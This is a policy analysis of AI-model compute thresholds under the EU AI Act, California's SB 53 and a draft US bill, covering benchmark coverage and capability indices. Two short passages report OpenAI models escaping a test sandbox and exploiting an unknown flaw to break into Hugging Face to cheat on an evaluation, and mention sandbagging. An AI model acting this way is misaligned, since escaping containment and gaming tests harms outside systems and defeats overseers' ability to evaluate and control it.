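Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of "notable" models above a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP. A model is notable if, for example, it is state of the art, widely used or highly cited. The forecast starts from spending on the largest training run, the price of computing and the length of training runs. It then assumes that other models' training compute will be spread out below the largest model's roughly as it has been since 2010.

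| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

All of these models would also be above the EU's threshold, along with every model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The forecast leaves out unannounced models and many that aren't notable, and it misses more of the latter as a threshold falls further behind the leading models. When Epoch AI made the forecast, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. It concluded that a regulator with a fixed threshold would have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

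Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The number of models overstates the work for companies, since a provider can reuse most of its process for assessing one model on the next, but it is a better guide to the Commission's workload.

By late 2026, the leading models had probably been trained with about 10^27 FLOP. This figure comes from a news report, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, which gives no explanation for it, but it is consistent with the longer trend. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached roughly 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, so 10^27 may be too low.

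When negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, two of the most advanced models were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates were trained with 2.1 × 10^25 and 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold was then between a fifth and a half of the compute used to train the leading models, and it is now about a hundredth. A company that trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP today must still notify the Commission and either accept the further duties or contest them, although most new models trained with that much compute are probably far from the most advanced.

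### Capable models below the line

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued mainly that the relationship between compute and capability changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller ones soon outperformed, including the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. By the Commission's formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens). Training the Llama model took about 7.2 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

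Both of those models were below the EU's line, but the same progress has since carried much stronger models under it. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a "mixture-of-experts" model. It has 671 billion parameters, divided into many small networks, and uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main run took about

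6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25, more than eleven times as much. (Somebody who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters in the formula would get 6.0 × 10^25 and place DeepSeek-V3 well above the line.)

The threshold can also miss small models from the leading companies. Epoch AI thinks, based on their size, that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The original GPT-4 is above the threshold, although o4-mini is much better at mathematics and programming. Developers often make small models by distillation, and the Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent model towards the small model's total.

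The o-series models also use more compute at run time, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. None of the compute used to answer customers counts as training compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token needs about 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 10^16 for one of 100,000. The longer answer may be far better, even though it comes from the same model with the same training compute.

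Hooker gave run-time computing as one reason why training compute is a poor guide to risk. Run-time computing also made Epoch AI's counting harder. Epoch AI's researchers did not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of o1 and o3, because those scores depend partly on computing done at run time.

The way companies count compute creates further gaps. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier warned that technical ambiguities in compute totals leave loopholes. They wanted accounting standards that are hard to game, don't discourage companies from reducing risks, and work the same way across companies and countries. The Commission's guidelines do well at not discouraging risk reduction, since safety testing doesn't add to the total. They do less well at preventing gaming, and distillation is only one of the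 reasons.

The guidelines also treat private and public synthetic data differently. Suppose a main training run takes 7 × 10^24 FLOP and generating its synthetic data takes another 4 × 10^24. If the developer keeps the data private, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is above the threshold. If the developer puts the data online, the wording seems to allow a total of 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, even though the model is just as capable.

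The Act also mentions only floating-point operations, a type of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. A developer that did most of its training with whole numbers could argue that hardly any of it counted toward the threshold. The gap is theoretical for now because developers rarely train large models that way, and a drafter can close it by adding "integer or".

These models could still face the extra duties, because a model below the compute threshold can be in the systemic-risk category. But somebody has to compare the model with its competitors and decide that it qualifies. DeepSeek-V3 would have been a plausible candidate in December 2024, but much less plausible a year later.

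It is also unclear how far the AI Act applies to models that a company never releases. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computer systems, and OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role". Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover such models. If a court disagreed, a company's most capable model could be far above the 10^25 threshold and still fall outside the Act while it stayed in-house. Epoch AI's counts also leave out such models, since they cover only publicly known ones.

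### A protein model outside both thresholds

Some models could be dangerous without being large or general. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, takes part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function and fills in the rest. This is useful for designing medicines and vaccines, but it might also help someone design a biological weapon.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They based these subjective judgements on the model's documentation, without experimental tests. Other researchers doubt that today's biological models add much to the danger, because an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory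 and practical skill.

Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3 as posing systemic risk even though it took only about 10^24 FLOP to train. They point out that the Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input, and that its preamble refers to models that make weapons easier to develop.

The main obstacle to regulating ESM3 under the Act is the definition of "general-purpose", not the compute threshold. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and under its guidelines these normally have to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 does none of this, so lowering the systemic-risk threshold to 10^24 or even 10^23 would not cover it. Qureshi and colleagues concluded that the Act did not meaningfully regulate ESM3, and that the quickest remedy would be for the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly.

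Their compute figure also needs correcting. They attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, and say that it is ten times above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. But 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite give only

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

which is about a fifteenth of that threshold. The same calculation for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, gives 4.5 × 10^23, much closer to the reported total. The 10^24 figure almost certainly belongs to the large version, which people can use only through the company's own filtered service.

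This weakens the legal argument for covering the small version, which is below even the lower threshold. But it strengthens the general point about compute, because the version that most worries Qureshi and colleagues, since anyone can run it without safeguards, took less than a thousandth of the compute in the systemic-risk threshold.

### Whether developers steer round the line

There is no public evidence that a developer has deliberately kept a model below 10^25 FLOP to avoid the EU's rules. The leading companies have little reason to do so, because they would have to give up about 99% of the computing they use for their best models and would fall behind their competitors. The temptation should be greatest for a smaller company that was planning a training run of, say, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and could manage with slightly less.

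Avoidance can leave too many cases just below a threshold and too few just above it, as the French labour data showed for firms with around 50 employees. Epoch AI's list has no obvious shortage of models just above the 10^25 compute threshold. It puts six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, including Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Mistral Large. It also puts some models slightly below the threshold, such as Meta's video generator Movie Gen.

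These figures can't settle the question, however, because a test for clustering needs data on models both above and below the line. Epoch AI was searching for models above it and made no complete list of those below. Some of the six came out before the threshold existed, and developers may not have planned to offer others in Europe.

The errors in compute estimates based on benchmark scores are also too large. Such an estimate could easily put a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP anywhere between 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Smaller errors than that would have hidden the bulge in the French data.

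Even with perfect figures, a cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP would be hard to interpret. Distilling a large model into a small one, or building a mixture-of-experts model, saves money as well as keeping a developer below the threshold. Developers would probably have done both without the AI Act, because a cheaper model is easier to sell. To show that they were deliberately avoiding the threshold, a researcher would need evidence of motive, such as internal emails, or a change in behaviour that cost alone can't explain. An example of such a change would be a cluster among companies that sell in the EU but not among companies that don't.

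The Commission is in a better position to look. Providers of models above the threshold must send it their estimates of training compute. It can also ask other providers of general-purpose models for technical documentation, which includes training compute, though many open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty. It could then check these figures against the records of the companies that rent out the chips.

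### The EU's argument over an update

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that the Commission would brief member states on its plans for the threshold on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. A group of experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision but wanted a rebuttal mechanism with it. The Act already allows providers to contest their classification, so a new mechanism would help only if it were quicker or easier to use, or also covered models below the threshold.

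The Commission preferred to keep the compute threshold separate from its wider plans to simplify the EU's digital rules. This made some legal sense, because the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it also meant that the 2026 simplification law didn't change it.

By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi, who described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market. He also noted that changing the figure makes companies less able to predict how the law will apply to them. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models were due to begin that August.

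The Act's threshold was still 10^25 in late July 2026. No change has been reported since, so it appears to be the same in early December.

The two sides' disagreement over the threshold's purpose helps explain the delay. If the purpose is to find the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as they improve. In December 2023 it was about a fifth of the largest known training run, and keeping that ratio for a largest run of 10^27 FLOP would put it at 2 × 10^26. A threshold meant to find models that could cause a particular harm, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, should fall, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, one that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would take only about 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, so the two purposes would imply thresholds that differ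 by a factor of 160.

The Act compares models with the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise the compute threshold. However, a model that can help with a weapon is no less dangerous after a competitor releases a better one.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also have had a large effect if the Commission had done it quickly. Epoch AI gave compute figures for 25 of its 33 models. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26, and Epoch AI called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. In mid-2025, the presumption would no longer have covered GPT-4o or either of Mistral's models. By late 2026, the leading companies' largest models would probably have been above 10^26, so the change would mostly have exempted older models, smaller models and those of companies further behind from the presumption.

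### The American dispute over the same number

The same argument arose in the United States in the autumn of 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a text, last edited on 29 September, that defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law on frontier models. The draft counts "integer or floating-point operations" and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Outside evaluators would examine the most powerful models every 180 days, and a federal court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

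Rijo could not confirm who wrote the draft bill because the document doesn't name Anthropic, but statements from the company leave little doubt that Anthropic did. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the bill a translation of those ideas into legislative language.

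David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the 10^25 threshold. He asked whether it was still the frontier in a post on 17 October, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a letter on 30 November asking again for federal rules. Sacks said the same day that the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, EconoTimes reported.

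The available figures support his point about the frontier. His prediction about startups is plausible if only the cost of compute is counted, because the same training run gets cheaper every year. Heim and Koessler put the compute cost of a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024. If prices fell by 30% a year, that compute would cost less than $1 million by 2030.

Anthropic (2026) proposed combining a compute threshold with financial ones. Its framework, published in June, would cover a developer only if it trains models above 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt however much compute it used to train its models.

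The draft bill seems to protect small companies less than the framework does. By Rijo's account, anyone who has trained or started to train a model above the compute threshold counts as a "frontier developer". The bill's $500 million revenue test apparently only separates its two tiers. If so, Sacks has a stronger case against the bill than against the framework behind it, though how strong depends on which duties apply to the lower tier.

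Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak, but they were less concerned with the compute figure. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Stanciuc reports that they complained the bill set no standards for evaluators and made it too hard to block a dangerous model. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Cimino also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the bill's "risk thresholds", but he meant the number of deaths and the amount of damage that would justify blocking a model, not the 10^25 compute threshold.

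Anthropic comes closest to answering Sacks in the June framework. It bases its criteria on what it currently thinks it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, so a model's distance from the leading models doesn't matter. Anthropic expects the compute needed may fall and says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. In the meantime, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

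An annual review would be more definite than the EU's duty to amend the figure "when necessary", which sets no date, but it would not oblige the agency to change anything. The agency would face the same disagreement as the Commission. Companies would ask for a higher number because the leading models now use more compute, while safety researchers could argue for a lower one because dangerous models now take less compute to train.

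## What gets tested once a law has named the risks

The compute threshold helps determine which providers must look for systemic risks, but not what they should test. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include anything from a pandemic to biased advice about mortgages. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) is more specific. Companies can use this voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, to show compliance.

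### Four named risks

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

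The company must also look for other risks by compiling a list, drawing on examples in the Code such as major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and child sexual abuse material. It then checks each one against the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could therefore drop discrimination from its list by concluding that less advanced models discriminate too, but it can't drop any of the four named risks this way.

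For each remaining risk, the company works out how the harm might happen, evaluates the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. It must finish these steps before it puts the model on the market. The Code requires testers to try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the attackers they are worried about would. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

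But the Code doesn't prescribe a particular test or set a score. Each company chooses how to measure the risks the Code names, defines its own levels of risk, and decides which are acceptable. New York's rule, by contrast, specifies exactly what auditors must calculate.

Benchmark scores have a formal role in one exemption. A company can shorten its assessment if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model may be one the company has already assessed or one that was on the market before the Code. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. This gives developers, who usually want high scores, a reason to want low ones, because a low score can save them work. The Code limits the opportunity for abuse by also requiring that the company know of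 no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

### How discrimination left the main list

The first draft of the Code named six risks, according to Latham & Watkins. Four were versions of those in the final Code, and the other two were large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made automated research part of "loss of human oversight" and kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a separate risk.

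The third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice, published in March 2025, moved discrimination to an optional list. Privacy and child sexual abuse material were already on a secondary list in the second draft, but companies had committed to considering them. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) describes two reasons for the change. The drafters seemed to read the EU AI Act as covering only risks that result from high-impact capabilities, and thought other laws dealt better with the risks they had moved.

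CDT disputed the first reason by citing research that found larger models processed African American English better but could also show more prejudice against its speakers. This suggests that some discrimination gets worse as models grow, but not that it is specific to the most advanced ones. The Act's definition uses the words "specific to", so the drafters had a reasonable textual argument.

CDT had a better answer to the second reason. The EU's rules for online platforms require risk assessments only from the largest services, and most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, not the models inside them. A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model may be unable to correct a bias in that model. Under the draft, the model's provider didn't have to tell the company what it had done to detect bias.

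The final Code is somewhat stricter than the third draft because signatories "will draw upon" the examples when they compile their lists. But after compiling its list, a signatory may still decide that it doesn't need to evaluate discrimination, the only harm measured under New York's law.

### California's definition of catastrophe

*California SB 53* (2025) is narrower than the EU's Code. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. Covered companies must publish a framework explaining how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

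| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale attacks, including by human attackers | A cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades its developer's or user's control |
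| Manipulation | Always assessed | Not a listed cause |
| Discrimination | Considered, then possibly dropped | Not a listed cause |
| Size of harm | "Significant impact", with no figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both the harm and one of the listed causes. Future of Privacy Forum's summary presents the two as alternatives, which makes the law look broader than it is. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the listed things. If a chatbot's faulty medical advice killed 60 people, for example, the deaths would not qualify, because bad advice is not a listed cause. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the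 definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information.

EU and California law also differ on hacking done with AI. If a criminal plans an attack and uses a model to find weaknesses in the target's software, the attack is a clear example of the EU's cyber offence. In California, the same attack could fall outside the listed cause because a human directed it.

No evaluation can directly measure whether a model will cause 50 deaths. Testers can measure how much a model helps with a step in making a weapon, but the number of casualties also depends on the attacker's skill, the target and the emergency response. The figure of 50 defines which scenarios companies should consider, and they must judge for themselves how likely those are. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly also analysed, set the figure at 100. The change to 50 probably wouldn't lead a company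 to run any test differently.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how the definitions differ. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models responsible had escaped from a secure test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, in order to cheat on an evaluation. Under the EU's Code, the break-in is evidence about both cyber offence and loss of control, however little damage it did. It also resembles two of California's listed causes, but a developer studying it under SB 53 would still have to ask whether a similar attack could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

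### What popular benchmarks measure

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well public benchmarks match the EU Code. The Code lists capabilities (things a model can do) and propensities (things it tends to do) as possible sources of risk. Prandi and colleagues chose five benchmarks from those that five leading developers reported using and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

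Experts first labelled 597 of the questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. Prandi and colleagues then compared three language models with the experts and used the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

Most of the questions tested whether a model gets facts wrong, is unreliable or shows bias. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the capabilities and propensities under the Code's four named risks. The last column of the table shows how many questions tested the capabilities closest to each risk.

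| Named risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the closest capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 |

For loss of control, the last column covers evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automating AI research.

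The benchmarks barely covered any of the four risks. The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading because it includes 104,640 questions on "hallucination", mostly from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional exam questions. Prandi and colleagues counted these because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, but getting a chemistry question wrong isn't manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Of the 844 questions under loss of control, 813 concerned "misalignment with human intent", and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories.

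The benchmarks covered discrimination much better. One specialised benchmark, BBQ, supplied about 54,000 questions on it. Although discrimination had this large, purpose-built public test, the drafters of the Code moved it off the main list and kept several risks that this collection barely covered.

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gaps. Gemini found 76% of the capability labels the experts had assigned. If it missed CBRN questions at the same rate, the true number would be about 22 instead of 17.

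The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, although writing code is relevant to both hacking and AI research. They also left out tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, despite noting that OpenAI and Anthropic used them, and they could not include confidential evaluations by outside groups. The study is therefore good evidence that a company couldn't satisfy the Code with these popular benchmarks alone, but weak evidence about how thoroughly developers test for dangerous capabilities in private.

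The study lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, while the final Code lists 14 and 10. The capability missing from the study's list is the ability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

### Tests designed for safety

Tests designed to detect dangerous behaviour should fit the Code better. Vanschoren (2025) reviewed these tests in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Vanschoren found that cybersecurity tests were fairly well developed, several groups were working on CBRN tests, and tests for harmful manipulation were at an early stage. One survey had collected 144 safety evaluations, but many covered only a narrow topic or contained questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

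Vanschoren was mainly interested in whether such tests could help decide which models belong in the systemic-risk category. A model with unremarkable general abilities might still help with a cyberattack, and a very capable one might not be especially dangerous. The study therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that combines general capability with results on safety benchmarks. The proposal would limit costs by reserving the most expensive tests for models that reach a capability threshold or that companies intend to use in high-risk fields.

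This could conflict with how the Commission treats safeguards. AI Luminate, one of the benchmarks in the study, measures how well a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal material. A developer can improve the score by training the model to refuse. But under the Commission's guidelines, safeguards are not a reason to take a model out of the category. If a good score were enough to remove it, a dangerous model might escape further duties because of protections that a skilled attacker could later get around. Vanschoren acknowledges that experts may circumvent fixed benchmarks and recommends adding adversarial testing by people.

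### Whether the law followed the companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that AI companies began voluntarily publishing their frameworks in September 2023, almost two years before the Code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. When METR, which evaluates AI models, first compared the frameworks that August, all those it studied used capability thresholds.

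The Code's drafters deliberately built on this work. In the second draft, the European Commission listed "established practice" among the considerations for selecting risks, meaning that existing work by companies, scientists or others had shown that some aspects of a risk could be assessed. A talk on the drafting, *The EU Code of Practice*, mentions more than ten workshops with model providers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the Code's required framework as similar to the companies' existing policies. According to Brookings, California's SB 53 turned voluntary commitments into legal duties with penalties.

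Critics saw this as a weakness. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission from groups including the 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, quotes the argument that the third draft would make compliance easy by adopting a framework that "many companies are already using". The letter replies that all but one of the industry frameworks the drafters cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks also left out bias.

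The risks that companies had neglected therefore largely went on the Code's second list. The drafters may have copied the companies' choices, but the Act's requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities could have produced the same result. The drafters also gave weight to risks that international reports already recognised, and companies may have drawn on similar sources.

The Code has probably influenced companies in return. By November 2025, at least one developer's framework used the Code's four risks as its primary categories. But companies also do things that neither law specifically requires. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025. If SB 53 covers eight at most, at least four of the 12 published theirs without California requiring it. OpenAI and Anthropic also used BBQ to test for bias, according to the documentation that Prandi and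 colleagues reviewed, although neither law names bias as a risk they must always test.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the Code's first draft, warned that effort spent on the named risks would leave too little for harms with stronger evidence. This could happen, since companies have limited staff and money. But before the Code existed, popular benchmarks already covered bias and factual errors a lot, and weapons or loss of control very little. More testing of the named risks might correct that imbalance, provided companies also keep running the older tests.

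### Companies' own wording

Both laws rely on companies to write much of the detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation increasingly uses companies' safety frameworks to hold them to account, and examines what each framework commits its company to do. It assesses 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

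A company can now get into legal trouble over a sentence it wrote voluntarily. In 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not followed its own framework, and the dispute was over the framework's wording. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for models that are "highly capable at hacking and able to work alone for long periods". A critic may think that a new model's hacking ability alone requires the safeguards, while the developer replies that the model meets only one of the two conditions. If regulators enforce such promises literally, companies have a reason to make them vaguer.

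Signatories to the EU's Code must interpret every commitment in light of the goal of assessing and reducing systemic risks, a rule meant to prevent narrow readings. They must also review their frameworks at least once a year and give the Commission's AI Office unredacted copies. California instead requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so outsiders can compare what a company promises with what it does.

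Judging whether a company has respected the purpose of its commitments takes more expertise than checking whether it has filed a document. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them itself, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Shortly before that date, Stan reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules.

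## Other ways to write the definition

The European Commission has asked outside experts how it might classify models without relying on compute alone. Its Joint Research Centre published six of their studies in October 2025, which advise the Commission but don't state its position. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a legal test should be easy to apply, hard to manipulate and useful for about two years. None of the proposed replacements does well on all three.

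### A capability index

The AI Act's underlying test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so one option is to measure capability directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's benchmark scores into one number and compares it with a reference model's.

The researchers start with a table of models and their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they subtract the average from each model's score and divide by the standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. They then use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the benchmark weights that make the models' weighted totals differ most. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, a model's weighted total is a rough measure of its general ability.

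With two benchmarks whose scores rise together, the method gives both a weight of 0.707. Suppose the average is 60% on the first, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 40% on the second, with a standard deviation of 20. A reference model scores 70% and 50%, which is 1 and 0.5 standard deviations above average, so its index is 0.707 × 1.5 = 1.06. A new model scores 65% and 70%, which is 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations above average. Its index is 0.707 × 2 = 1.41, which puts it above the threshold even though it scored lower than the reference model on the first benchmark.

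Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (questions on academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). With scores written as fractions, the result was

Index = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative reference, the line was at 0.99. Nine of the 33 models were on or above it. The table shows some of them, with the compute figures discussed earlier.

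| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Index | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 73.9% | 59.6% | 88.0% | 93.9% | 2.53 | probably below 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
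| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The index includes three capable models that the compute threshold misses and excludes Llama 3.1 405B, which the threshold covers. It fits the Act's definition better than compute does.

The statistics add little, however, because the four benchmarks have almost equal influence and a plain average of the scores puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplified version, which would be easier for companies and courts to check.

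The choice of average can determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Burden and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring four broad cognitive abilities, and they compare several kinds of mean for combining the scores. A model that scores 0.9 on three abilities and 0.3 on the fourth has an ordinary mean of 0.75 but a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, of 0.6. If the threshold were 0.7, the model would be general-purpose under the ordinary mean but not under the harmonic mean.

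Models near the line would also cause disputes. Mistral Large had an index of 0.94, and four more correct answers among GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have put it over the line. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every score, and found that the ranking barely changed. But errors of that size would push Mistral Large over a fixed line about a third of the time. A provider also can't calculate a model's index before training, although it can calculate the compute.

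### How fast an index ages

Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three best models scored within one percentage point of its maximum. They thought HumanEval might no longer separate the leading models by May 2025, before their study was published, and that MMLU-Pro was close to that point. They chose GPT-4o as the reference model in February 2025, but by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic choice. Perfect scores on all four tests give an index of only 4.90, and o3-mini already had 3.11 in early 2025.

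Harder benchmarks may not last much longer. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1% at first and 70% or more by November. In March the test could hardly have distinguished the models, because they all failed it. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the line and the test instructions every six months. That schedule would have given a regulator one chance to react between March and November. The safety benchmarks in Vanschoren's proposed dual trigger would need the same upkeep.

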